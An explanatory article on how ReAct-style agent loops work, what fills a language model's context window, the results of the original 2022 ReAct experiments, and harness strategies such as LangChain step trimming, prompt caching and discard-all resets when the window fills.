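# ReAct agent loops and what happens when their context window fills

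## How an agent loop works and what a context window holds

A language-model agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions that the model's output requests. Examples include coding assistants that edit files and run tests, and research assistants that search the web before they answer. Most agents run the same loop. The model writes some reasoning and names a tool, then an ordinary program runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text for the next round. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop its usual name, a contraction of "reasoning" and "acting". Each round adds text, and a model can take in only a limited amount at once. An agent that works for long enough reaches that limit, so its designers have to choose what the model will no longer see.

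### Tokens, the window and the missing memory

Language models process text in units called tokens. A token may be a single character or a whole short word, and a long word breaks into several tokens. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token in Gemini models is about four characters, so 100 tokens are 60 to 80 English words. Other companies' models divide text somewhat differently, but the ratio is good enough for rough estimates.

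The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one call. Sources differ on whether this includes the model's response. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of how agents shorten their records, defines the window as a limit on the input alone. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *Context windows*, also counts the response. This broader definition suits agents better because a prompt that fills the whole window leaves no room for the model to answer.

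A model keeps what it learned in training in its weights, the fixed numbers that define it, but it remembers nothing of a conversation from one call to the next unless the conversation is sent again. In an agent, the harness sends it. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that builds each prompt, runs the tools and decides what stays in the context. Anthropic explains in a support article that developers who call Claude directly send back the system prompt, the tools, the earlier messages and the earlier reasoning with every exchange. OpenAI can also store past responses on its own servers, and the developer then sends only an identifier. This reduces the developer's bookkeeping but frees no space in the model's context window, because the stored history still has to enter it.

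The harness has no comparable limit. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that agents often store the full transcript of a session on disk. The context window limits only how much the model can take in during one call.

### The loop in pseudocode

The accumulated record of all steps so far is the scratchpad. One step is a thought, an action (the tool call) and an observation (the tool's result). Stripped of error handling, the harness does this:

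```
scratchpad = empty
repeat at most MAX_STEPS times:
    prompt = system prompt + tool descriptions + task + scratchpad
    output = model(prompt)          # a thought, then an action
                                    # or a final answer
    if output holds a final answer:
        return the answer
    observation = run_tool(output.action)
    scratchpad = scratchpad + output + observation
return "no answer within the step limit"
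```

The model receives a prompt, produces a thought and an action, and stops. The harness then runs the tool, adds the model's output and the observation to the scratchpad, and rebuilds the whole prompt, which is now longer. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches the step limit, which keeps an agent from repeating itself indefinitely. Yao and colleagues set the limit at seven steps for one question set and five for another, but current agents run much longer.

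A product such as Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, wraps a second loop around this one. Tirmazi and colleagues, who use Codex as their reference, describe an outer loop that waits for the user's messages and an inner ReAct loop that handles a single message and ends when the model responds without requesting a tool. One message can set off dozens of inner rounds. In their version, the harness also checks before every call whether the record still fits and shortens it if it does not, a step missing from the pseudocode above. They report that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Goose share this core design.

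In this invented example of a scratchpad, the agent has two tools, one that lists the files in a folder and one that reads a file.

```
Task: Which warehouse shipped more parcels in March, North or South?

Thought 1: I need the March records. I will see which files exist.
Action 1: list[records]
Observation 1: north_march.txt, south_march.txt, staff_rota.txt

Thought 2: The North file should give a total.
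Action 2: read[north_march.txt]
Observation 2: North, March. Parcels shipped: 4,120. Returned: 96.

Thought 3: Now the same figure for South.
Action 3: read[south_march.txt]
Observation 3: South, March. Parcels shipped: 3,877. Returned: 41.

Thought 4: 4,120 is more than 3,877, so the answer is North.
Action 4: finish[North]
```

Three full steps and a closing answer take four calls to the model. The file list from the first step goes into the prompts of the second, third and fourth calls, including the entry for the staff rota, which the task never needs. The model can make the comparison in its last thought only because the figure for North is still in the prompt. If the harness had deleted the second step to save space, the model would have had only one figure, and its best option would have been to read the file again.

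### From parsed text to structured tool calls

The trace follows the 2022 format, which is all plain text. The prompt contained a few human-written worked examples, the model continued the pattern, and the harness searched the output for a line beginning with "Action" to find which tool to run. The format was fragile because a misspelled or badly bracketed action gave the harness nothing to run, and because the model, unless stopped, would go on to write a plausible observation of its own. The harness therefore had to stop generation at the word "Observation".

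Today's models produce tool calls as structured data. The harness sends the prompt along with a schema for each tool, which is a machine-readable description of the tool's name, its parameters and what it does. When the model calls a tool, its output includes a separate object with the tool's name and arguments. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the next request. If one response contains several calls, the harness adds their results to the scratchpad together.

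The thoughts have changed more. In the old format, a thought was ordinary text that a harness could keep, shorten or delete. Current models do most of their thinking in separate reasoning tokens, which they generate before the visible response and between tool calls. OpenAI's service returns this reasoning as opaque items that the harness can pass back but cannot read. Anthropic returns encrypted blocks with a cryptographic signature, and requires the harness to send the relevant block back unmodified along with a tool's result. A harness can therefore keep or drop a piece of reasoning, but cannot shorten it.

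The visible text, tool calls, tool results and reasoning all count against the context window, whether or not the developer can see the reasoning. Reasoning can be the largest part of a response. In a sample usage record from the June 2026 edition of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. On hard problems, reasoning runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

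Whether reasoning from earlier turns stays in the context window depends on the model, and the defaults have moved towards keeping it. Anthropic's service removes it on older models and keeps it on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models. OpenAI began keeping it by default with GPT-5.6. Developers can override the default on many of these models.

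A "turn" in this documentation runs from one user message to the next, so it can contain many steps of the loop. Both companies tell developers to pass the reasoning back within a turn, even on the older models. The difference in defaults hardly matters for an agent that receives one task and works alone for an hour, because the reasoning accumulates either way.

For some accounts and models, Anthropic now returns an error if a harness has changed the system prompt, the tools or the messages before an old block of reasoning since the model produced that block. The developer can have the affected blocks dropped so that the request goes through. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 also changes how reasoning is preserved after an edit to the earlier part of a conversation, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory. Deleting an old tool result to save space may therefore also remove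 some of the reasoning that came after it.

### What shares the window

Five things compete for the same space at every call:

- the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions (Codex's runs to several hundred lines)
- the descriptions of the tools
- the task, together with any files that the harness loads at the start
- the scratchpad
- room for the output, reasoning included

The system prompt, the tool descriptions and the task stay roughly constant during a run. The scratchpad grows. The condition for another step is simply

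fixed part + scratchpad + room for output ≤ context window.

The leading models of late 2026 have windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic gives that figure for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, among others, with up to 128,000 tokens of output per request; its older models have 200,000-token windows. OpenAI's reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. The input and output limits add up to the full window, so OpenAI in effect reserves the room for output in advance. If the fixed part of the input takes 22,000 tokens, the scratchpad can grow to 900,000. TrustList lists the same limits for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*, Google's documentation gives a window of one million tokens for that model, which was released a day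 later.

A million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 English words by Google's ratio. An agent can fill a window of that size by reading fifty program files of 2,000 lines each, since a file that long comes to 20,000 tokens at 40 characters a line. Staying well below the limit can save money and improve accuracy. If a request has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI charges double for all of its input and one and a half times the usual price for all of its output. Anthropic keeps its standard price across the full million, except on Haiku 5.5, where prompts above 100,000 tokens cost more. Accuracy tends to fall as the input grows, even when everything fits, an effect known as context rot.

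Providers handle the context window's limit differently. A request that exceeds the limit is called an overflow. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's service rejects it with an error. If the input fits but the requested output might not, Anthropic's newer models start generating anyway and stop if they reach the limit. OpenAI warns that a model can run out of tokens while reasoning, before it produces any visible text, and the developer still pays for those tokens. It advises reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first, then adjusting.

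Most models receive no running count of the space left in their context window. Anthropic's service provides one only to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, after each tool call. The harness therefore generally has to track usage. It can estimate a prompt's size before sending it and read the number of tokens used from the usage figures in each response.

### Three ways to run out of room

Usually the scratchpad fills gradually. *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), by Earendil, the company behind the coding agent Pi, describes a conversation that grows with every message and tool result until the next request returns an error. Saturation is the point at which the scratchpad leaves no room for another step. A harness that tracks the scratchpad's length can detect that saturation is near, and by then it has a long record, some of which is surely dispensable. It can delete old steps, blank out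 old results or have a model write a summary. It can also start again with an empty conversation, but Earendil notes that this loses earlier decisions and unresolved work.

A single tool result can also overflow the context window by itself. For example, a log file or the output of a simulation may contain several million tokens. This can happen when the scratchpad is nearly empty, so a harness that checks only for gradual growth will not catch it in advance. Deleting old steps does not help, because the result is larger than the whole window. A model with the same window cannot summarize the result in one pass either, because the result does not fit in its window. The harness has to split the result into pieces, or store it outside the context and give the model a way to look up parts of it.

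Finally, the input may exceed the window before the first step, as when a user asks a question about all of a few thousand documents. The harness then has no history to shorten and little basis for choosing what to leave out, because the relevant passage could be anywhere and no model has read any of the text. An oversized tool result poses the same problem. The harness has a better basis for choosing when a scratchpad fills slowly, because the model has read every old step at least once and its later thoughts may already contain the part that mattered.

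## The original ReAct experiments of 2022

ReAct began as a way of prompting a model, and a full context window was hardly a concern in the first experiments. Yao and colleagues, at Princeton and Google, wanted to combine two mostly separate lines of research. One used models that reasoned in writing but couldn't look anything up, and the other used models that chose actions without writing down their reasons.

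On the reasoning side, chain-of-thought prompting, by Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Scratchpad, by Maxwell Nye and colleagues (2021), did something similar by fine-tuning a model, or training it further, on the intermediate steps of computations. On the acting side, WebGPT, by Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues (2021), answered questions using a web browser, but it learned to do so from expensive human feedback and produced no explicit reasoning. The closest earlier work was Inner Monologue, by Wenlong Huang and colleagues (2022), a robot planner that fed reports from the robot's surroundings back into the model's prompt. Yao and colleagues credit it as the first closed loop of this sort and built on it, but they objected that its "monologue" covered only the state of the surroundings and what remained to be done.

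### A thought as an action

The formal idea is short. At time t an agent receives an observation o(t) from its environment and chooses an action a(t) from a set A of permitted actions. It chooses on the basis of the context, which is everything it has observed and done so far:

c(t) = (o(1), a(1), …, o(t−1), a(t−1), o(t))

The policy, written π(a(t) | c(t)), gives the probability of each action in that context. In a language-model agent, the model plays the part of the policy. ReAct enlarges the set of actions to

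Â = A ∪ L

where L is the space of language, meaning any text at all. An action from L is a thought. It does nothing to the environment, so no observation comes back, and its only effect is to lengthen the context:

c(t+1) = (c(t), thought)

Writing a thought helps, even though it adds no outside information, because a language model predicts its next words from the words already in its context. The thought becomes part of the basis for the next action. Without thoughts, the model has to choose the right command directly from the whole record. Yao and colleagues give an example from a household game in which the agent must put a clean knife on a countertop. An agent that only acts picks up the knife and tries to clean it at the sink without having walked there. The ReAct agent first writes that it has the knife and now needs to go to the sink, and then goes there. Both agents had the facts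 they needed in their records, but the ReAct agent's thought restated the relevant ones at the end of its record, as the next thing to do.

The model also used thoughts to break a goal into parts, pull a date out of a retrieved paragraph, supply common knowledge (lettuce is probably in the fridge), and propose a new search term after a failed search.

An agent could hardly discover useful thoughts by trial and error, because L, the space of possible thoughts, is unlimited. The method therefore needs a model that has already learned a great deal about language. Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and did not change its weights. They showed it the format with one to six worked examples in the prompt, which people had written by typing their thoughts above the actions they took. In the question-answering examples, a thought came before every action,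 but in longer tasks thoughts were sparse and the model decided when to write one.

### Questions and claims about Wikipedia

HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. Its score, exact match, counts an answer as right only if it matches the reference answer. FEVER is a set of claims, and the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports each claim, refutes it or contains too little information to tell.

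The model received only the question or the claim. It could search for a Wikipedia article, look up a string within the article, or finish with an answer. A search returned the first five sentences of the article, or five similar titles if no article had that name. A lookup returned the next sentence containing the string. Yao and colleagues chose tools much weaker than the retrieval systems of the day because they wanted the model to find things by reasoning about where to look, as a person using Wikipedia would.

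The comparison methods used the same worked examples as ReAct, with parts removed. The chain-of-thought examples had no actions or observations, and the examples for the agent that only acts had no thoughts.

| Method (PaLM-540B unless noted) | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, majority of 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
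| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then majority vote if it gives no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, then ReAct if no answer wins half the votes | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best system trained on the task | 67.5 | 89.5 |

ReAct beat acting alone by only about two points on both HotpotQA and FEVER. On HotpotQA it did slightly worse than both chain of thought and answering from memory without reasoning or tools, so looking things up with this search tool brought no net gain there. It did better on FEVER, scoring 60.9 against 56.3 for chain of thought. Yao and colleagues explain that a true claim and a false one may differ by a small detail, which a model is better off checking than remembering. They also found that some reference answers were out of date. For a question about the size of a hotel, ReAct found the current figure, but it didn't match the dataset's answer.

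The best results came from combining the two kinds of method. The combination that scored 35.1 on HotpotQA used the majority vote only when ReAct had not answered within its step limit. Its whole gain of 7.7 points over plain ReAct therefore came from runs that ended without an answer. At least one run in thirteen must have ended that way, and probably many more did, because the vote was right on only a third of questions overall.

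### A household game and a web shop

ALFWorld, the source of the knife example, is a text game set in a simulated household. The agent types commands such as "go to fridge 1" to complete chores. A game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps, so it tests whether an agent can keep track of a long task.

ReAct completed 71% of 134 unseen games and the acting-only agent 45%. Each figure comes from the agent's best of six prompts, which differed in their choice and order of worked examples. ReAct averaged 57% over the six, which better reflects what a user would get from a prompt picked at random. Its worst prompt scored 48%, above the best acting-only result. BUTLER, an earlier agent trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of chore, reached 37%.

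The content of the thoughts also mattered. Yao and colleagues rewrote the worked examples in the style of Inner Monologue, with frequent thoughts that only broke down the current goal or named the current subgoal. This version left out the thoughts that note when a subgoal is complete, pick the next one and suggest where an object is likely to be. It reached 53% with its best prompt and 48% on average, and its agents often misjudged whether they had finished a subgoal.

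A single example also gives some direct evidence that an agent's thoughts steer what it does next. In a failed ALFWorld run, a person deleted a hallucinated sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then completed the chore. Such edits aren't possible with the many current models whose reasoning is encrypted.

WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, in which the agent must buy an item that fits a written instruction. A purchase succeeds only if the item meets every requirement. With one worked example in the prompt, ReAct succeeded on 40.0% of 500 instructions, while acting without reasoning succeeded on 30.1%. An agent trained to imitate about a thousand human shopping sessions succeeded on 29.1%, and expert humans on 59.6%.

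One instruction was to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. The acting-only agent opened the first search result and bought a hundred-pack of strawberry banana crisps for $85. The ReAct agent compared the three results in a thought, opened the third and chose the right flavour and pack size. In the thought just before those choices, the agent named the six-pack, but it then clicked the sixteen-pack, so a thought influences the next action without determining it.

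Yao (2023) repeated the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3 in *ReAct Prompting*, the public release of the code. GPT-3 did better than PaLM on ALFWorld (78.4% against 70.9%) and marginally better on HotpotQA, but worse on FEVER (54 against 62.2) and WebShop (35.8% against 40%). The method clearly works on a second model, but it is harder to tell how much the thoughts contribute to GPT-3's results, because Yao gives no acting-only results for it.

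### How the runs failed

Yao and colleagues wanted to know why ReAct trailed chain of thought on HotpotQA, so they classified 200 answers by hand, 50 right and 50 wrong from each method. Reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for chain of thought. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. In the other 29%, the answer was arguably right but did not match the dataset's label. For example, the agent gave a psychologist's nationality as "Israeli" where the label was "Israeli-American".

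None of ReAct's failures came from hallucination, meaning invented facts or reasoning, compared with 56% of chain of thought's failures. This is the paper's strongest evidence for giving a model access to a source, although the samples are small. ReAct still relied on hallucinated facts or reasoning in 6% of its right answers, compared with 14% for chain of thought. In one case, the agent was asked whether the board game San Marco or About Time came out first. It found a district of Venice and a 2013 film instead of the games, concluded that San Marco was older, and was marked correct.

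One pattern among the reasoning errors was specific to ReAct: the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and failed to break out of the loop. Yao and colleagues called the pattern frequent but gave no separate count. They suspected that the cause was greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. They suggested beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations, as a possible fix but did not test it.

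Two of the ALFWorld runs printed in full in the ReAct paper show agents stuck in loops. The acting-only agent with the unwashed knife gets the reply "Nothing happens" and then cycles through the same six commands until the record breaks off. The Inner Monologue version puts the dirty knife on the countertop, writes that it needs to put the knife on the countertop, tries again, and repeats that thought and command to the end. Its thoughts didn't help because they never mentioned that the knife still needed cleaning.

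In both runs, the prompt contained the model's full record, including every "Nothing happens". An agent can evidently repeat itself without having lost any of its history, so a loop in a much longer run does not prove that the harness deleted something important. But each round of a loop adds another copy of the same text to the scratchpad, which wastes space in the context window during a long run.

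### Why the window rarely filled

The scratchpads in these experiments were short mainly because the tools returned little text. Yao's released code limited each model output to 100 tokens, and a five-sentence Wikipedia result is perhaps 200 tokens, so seven steps add about 2,000. ALFWorld runs could last 49 turns, but a typical observation was a single line, such as "The cabinet 2 is closed."

The limits of seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER helped too. Yao and colleagues found that allowing more steps did not improve the results. Only 0.84% of the trajectories that ended in a correct answer on HotpotQA took seven steps, and only 1.33% of those on FEVER took five. An agent that had not found the answer by then was unlikely to find it. When an agent reached the limit, the HotpotQA code submitted an empty answer.

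The ReAct experiments did run into the length limit in another part of the prompt, the worked examples. Complex tasks with many possible actions need more of these, and according to the ReAct paper they can "easily go beyond the input length limit of in-context learning". Because the examples are a fixed part of the prompt, they could exceed the limit before the agent had taken a single step.

The researchers proposed fine-tuning as a solution, so that the model would learn from training rather than from examples in the prompt. They fine-tuned two smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, on 3,000 ReAct trajectories that had ended in correct answers. With prompting alone, ReAct was the worst of the four methods on HotpotQA at these sizes, because the models could not learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples. After fine-tuning, ReAct was the best of the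 four. The fine-tuned 8-billion model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the full PaLM-540B.

WebShop observations take up more of the context window because each one is a whole web page. Sridhar, Lo and colleagues report in *Hierarchical Prompting Assists Large Language Model on Web Navigation* (2023) that the 2022 experiments showed the model only the top three search results. The developer nicholaschenai, who adapted ReAct to another web benchmark in *webarena-chat-react*, writes that the original method also kept only the most recent characters of the record to manage its length. This account is second-hand, and the released code for HotpotQA and ALFWorld doesn't shorten the record this way. If the account is right, some ReAct agents were already losing their early steps in 2022.

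Sridhar and colleagues tested ReAct with the full pages restored. With code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model with a window of about 8,000 tokens, ReAct succeeded on 23.4% of instructions. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose window was about 4,000, it succeeded on 3.0%, and they report that the prompt often exceeded the window. Their own method, which uses a separate prompt to condense each page before the acting model sees it, succeeded on 30.2% and 12.6% with the same two models. Its success rate also fell by more than half on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the smaller window probably doesn't fully explain ReAct's drop. But the gap between the methods was widest in trajectories of more than 11 steps, where ReAct's average score was 7.4 out of 100 and theirs was 38.2.

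They also gave the model condensed pages and had it act without thoughts, which beat ReAct by a clear margin. They conclude that models need to reason at length partly because they process long, cluttered observations poorly. If so, ReAct's thoughts on WebShop served in large part to pick out the relevant part of a page.

### What later work kept

ReAct's inventors presented L, the space of thoughts, as new. They added it to a general description of an agent whose context already contained everything since the start. By 2026, however, researchers who study context limits were mostly using "ReAct" to mean an agent that appends everything and deletes nothing. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) defines a ReAct-style agent this way, and describes the append-only design as common but prone to context rot.

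That makes the loop a natural baseline. In *ACM* (2026), a study of agents that manage their own context, the ReAct agent keeps its entire history word for word and runs until it answers or reaches 128,000 tokens. *ContextRender* (2026) also compares several ways of shortening the history against a ReAct agent that keeps all of it. Runs are now much longer than in 2022. In *ReSum* (2025), failed runs by web-search agents often exceeded 32,000 tokens.

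Some designers still keep the loop short on purpose. *BLAGENT* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) uses a ReAct agent in a system that finds the file responsible for a software bug. An ordinary search first narrows the code to a few candidate files, and the agent then inspects outlines of those files and scores them. It never explores the whole codebase, which limits its work.

Worked examples have largely disappeared from prompts. *WebSailor* (2025) describes a search agent that still alternates thoughts, tool calls and results, with up to 30 calls per run, but it learned this pattern through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, much as the 2022 fine-tuning results suggested was possible. Examples in the prompt can hurt performance even for models without such training. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) reports that models often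 copied irrelevant details from the examples, and that clear instructions without examples worked better.

WebShop is also still in use. In *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026), the agents receive instructions, the shopping goal, the current page and a list of available actions, with no worked example. If the history would push the prompt past 13,000 characters, a little over 3,000 tokens, the harness omits the entire history and the agent continues from the goal and the current page alone.

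## Dropping the oldest steps when the window fills: LangChain and later search agents

When an agent's early steps disappear from the context window, a program has deleted them. That program may be the harness, the provider's service or the software that runs the model. Nothing in the model or the loop itself removes early steps, though people often describe them as falling out of the window when new ones arrive.

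### What happens at the limit

OpenAI's service, like Anthropic's, returns an error when the context window overflows. CNOE's *Auto Context Management for LangGraph Agents* (2025), a design note from an open-source project for cloud engineering teams, reproduces one such error. The messages came to 186,014 tokens, the model's limit was 128,000, and the service rejected the request with error code 400 instead of shortening the prompt. Sending the same request again would produce the same error, so an agent whose harness doesn't handle overflow stops.

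Some serving software cuts an overlong prompt to fit without returning an error, so the developer may never learn that the model worked without its instructions or half of its record. Providers also offer deletion openly. In September 2025, Anthropic announced a feature that automatically removes stale tool results. Two months later, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, it compared its models with GPT-5 runs that used "auto-truncation".

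Otherwise the harness has to delete messages. CNOE's harness counts the stored tokens whenever a new user message arrives. If there are more than 100,000, it keeps the system messages and the ten most recent other messages, and deletes the rest. The gap between 100,000 and 128,000 leaves room for the tool descriptions and the response. The published code checks only once per user message, so a long run in answer to a single message could still overflow the window.

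### Trimming in LangChain

LangChain is a widely used open-source framework for building agents. In its original design, a component called AgentExecutor runs the loop. The prompt template contains a placeholder named `agent_scratchpad`, which the harness fills with the steps so far before each model call.

A setting called `trim_intermediate_steps` controls how many steps go in. According to LangChain's *trim_intermediate_steps*, the reference entry for the setting, the default is -1, which means no trimming. The developer can supply a number or a function instead. Supermodel's *_prepare_intermediate_steps()* reproduces the source code, which amounts to this:

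```
if the setting is a whole number N above 0:
    send only the newest N steps
else if the setting is a function:
    send whatever the function returns
else:
    send every step
```

A positive number gives a sliding window, in which each new step pushes out the oldest one. The code sends the model a shortened copy of the list, while the harness keeps every step. CNOE's harness, by contrast, deletes old messages from the stored conversation.

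The number is a count of steps, regardless of their length. Ten steps may fit in the window if they are short but not if each returns a long web page, so a developer who relies on the number has to set it for the longest results the tools are likely to return. The developer can instead use a function that measures tokens.

LangChain's default of appending the full scratchpad at every step could overflow the context window of the semiconductor failure-analysis agent described in *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents*. The agent ran on Mixtral, with a window of 32,000 tokens, or on one of two Llama 3 models, with windows of about 8,000. Its designers overrode LangChain's function for creating agents so that it trimmed the scratchpad to half the available window. On the Llama models, that left about 4,000 tokens for everything the agent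 had done.

LangChain's newer framework, LangGraph, also keeps every message by default, though the developer can supply a function that edits the list of messages before each call. In both frameworks, an agent with default settings will overflow its context window if the task is long enough.

### A worked example

Suppose the fixed part of the prompt takes 4,000 tokens and each step takes 2,000, with 300 for the thought and action and 1,700 for the observation. The window holds 32,000 tokens, and the harness reserves 2,000 for the output. That limits the input to 30,000 tokens and leaves 26,000 for the scratchpad, enough for thirteen steps.

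| Call | Steps in the prompt | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 6,000 |
| 8 | 7 | 18,000 |
| 14 | 13 | 30,000 |
| 15, untrimmed | 14 | 32,000 (too long) |
| 15, without step 1 | 13 | 30,000 |

The fourteenth call just fits in the window and produces a fourteenth step. The fifteenth call then overflows unless the harness removes something. If the harness removes the oldest step each time, it deletes step 1 before call 15, step 2 before call 16, and so on until the run ends.

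The total input grows much faster than the scratchpad because the harness sends the early steps again at every call. Write P for the fixed part and s for the length of a step. Call number i contains i − 1 earlier steps, so its input is P + (i − 1)s. Adding up the first n calls gives

nP + s(0 + 1 + … + (n − 1)) = nP + s · n(n − 1)/2.

For fourteen calls, this comes to 14 × 4,000 + 2,000 × 91 = 238,000 tokens, almost eight times the length of the longest prompt. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. In a window large enough for 28 calls, the total would be 868,000 tokens, more than three and a half times as much for twice as many calls. With a sliding window of thirteen steps, every call after the fourteenth has 30,000 tokens of input, so the total for 28 calls is 658,000.

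### Why the oldest steps go first

Deleting the oldest steps first assumes that they matter least, which is usually reasonable. The next action tends to depend on what happened in the last few steps, such as the page the agent just opened or the error it is trying to fix. The task normally stays in the prompt because it sits above the scratchpad, in the fixed part. Some designs lose less information by replacing the old steps with a summary. In *AgentBrew*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use applications such as GitHub and Notion, where a single run often exceeds 100,000 tokens. They kept the three latest steps in full and had a model summarize the rest.

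A harness has to remove a tool call and its result together, because model providers generally reject a result that has no matching call. LangChain's AgentExecutor stores each call and its result as a pair, so dropping old steps can't separate them. CNOE's published code counts individual messages and doesn't check that calls and results stay together.

The guess is wrong when something early still matters. CNOE's harness deletes old user messages too, so a user's instruction at the start of a conversation not to touch a particular server will eventually disappear. Evidence can disappear in the same way. Suppose the agent in the worked example uses its second step to rule out a candidate answer. From call 16 on, the prompt no longer shows this unless a later thought repeats it. The agent may find the same candidate again and use another step to rule it out. That step pushes out another old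 result, which the agent may then have to look up again.

LangChain's guide to moving from AgentExecutor to LangGraph shows the extreme case, in which a trimming function deletes every step. The guide calls this giving the agent "amnesia". The example asks the agent to call a tool four times in sequence. The agent called it fifteen times before a stop condition ended the run, and the LangGraph version called it twelve times before reaching the limit. Every prompt was identical to the first, so the model could not tell that it had already called the tool.

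Discarding only the thoughts can also hurt performance. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, found that discarding the model's reasoning at every turn led to failure on long tasks, such as coding sessions of more than 100 turns. Keeping all of the reasoning quickly filled the context window and blocked further tool calls, so the team kept only the reasoning since the latest user instruction. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report by Liu, Mei and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, likewise reports that when the harness discarded earlier reasoning, the model had to reason through the entire problem again for each tool call.

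### What trimming does to the cache

Prompt caching makes it much cheaper to resend the same steps at every call. A model's computation for a token depends on all the tokens before it. If a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored computation for that beginning and process only what follows. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 launched at $5.00 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million cached input tokens, plus a charge for cache storage.

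Caching works best when an agent only appends, because each prompt then begins with the whole of the previous one. In the worked example, only 30,000 of the 238,000 input tokens are new when sent. At Opus 4.5 prices, the input for the fourteen calls costs about 25 cents with caching, excluding the storage charge, compared with $1.19 without a cache.

Deleting the oldest step makes most of the cache unusable. The 4,000 tokens in the fixed part of the prompt still come from the cache. But step 2 now sits where step 1 used to be, so the stored computation for step 2 and everything after it no longer applies, and the provider has to process all 26,000 tokens of the scratchpad again. If the harness trims one step before every call, only the fixed 4,000 tokens are reused for the rest of the run.

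A harness can avoid most of the cost by deleting a large block at once. Suppose it removes the seven oldest steps when the fifteenth call would overflow the window. That call has to reprocess the seven remaining steps, but the next six calls only append, so the cache works normally until the scratchpad is full again. The table gives averages for the calls after the scratchpad first fills, at the same prices.

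| What the harness deletes when there is no room | Input tokens per call | Tokens not in the cache | Input cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oldest step | 30,000 | 26,000 | 13.2 cents |
| The seven oldest steps | 24,000 | about 3,700 | 2.9 cents |
| Every step | 17,000 | about 1,900 | 1.7 cents |

Most of the saving from block deletion comes from the cache, since the prompts are only a fifth shorter on average. But block deletion leaves the model with between seven and thirteen past steps, while a sliding window would always keep thirteen. Deleting everything costs the least per call, but that figure excludes the extra calls an agent may need to repeat lost work.

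Caching matters even more when runs are long. *REDSearcher* (2026), by Chu, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu and two universities, describes a web-search agent whose training runs often reached 128,000 tokens. The researchers call cache reuse critical at that length, so they sent all requests from one run to the same inference engine, which held the stored computation.

### Deleting everything

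REDSearcher is also an example of the last row of the table. Its harness uses a strategy called discard-all. When the context passes a preset share of the window, the harness removes every past thought, action and observation. It keeps the original question and a minimal description of the task, and the agent begins again. The prompt goes from

(question, step 1, step 2, …, step t)

back to

(question).

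Chu and colleagues credit the method to two earlier reports, *DeepSeek-V3.2* and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's researchers needed it for BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. More than 20% of the test cases exceeded their model's window of 128,000 tokens. They tried three strategies for when the context passed 80% of the window: summarizing the record and restarting, deleting the first 75% of the tool-call history, and deleting all of that history.

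Without any of these, the model scored 51.4. Summaries raised the score to as much as 60.2, with runs averaging 364 steps. Discard-all reached 67.6, and the researchers rated it more efficient than summaries. They also ran several independent attempts in parallel and took the answer from the one with the fewest steps, which did about as well as discard-all but used many more steps.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* likens discard-all to the "new context tool" in Anthropic's system card, but Anthropic's tool let Claude choose when to start a new context, and a separate memory tool let it keep notes outside the context window. Each context could hold 200,000 tokens, and a run could use up to a million across resets. With discard-all, the harness resets the context at a fixed threshold, and nothing the agent has learned is kept.

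Other developers of search agents soon adopted the simpler version. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which describes a medical search agent, reports gains of about ten points on the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp. *SearchArt* (July 2026) still uses the method.

| Agent and benchmark | Keeping everything | With discard-all |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, BrowseComp | 51.4 | 67.6 |
| REDSearcher, BrowseComp | 42.1 | 57.4 |
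| REDSearcher, BrowseComp in Chinese | 49.8 | 58.2 |
| QuarkMedSearch, BrowseComp | 47.0 | 57.6 |
| QuarkMedSearch, BrowseComp in Chinese | 57.6 | 67.1 |

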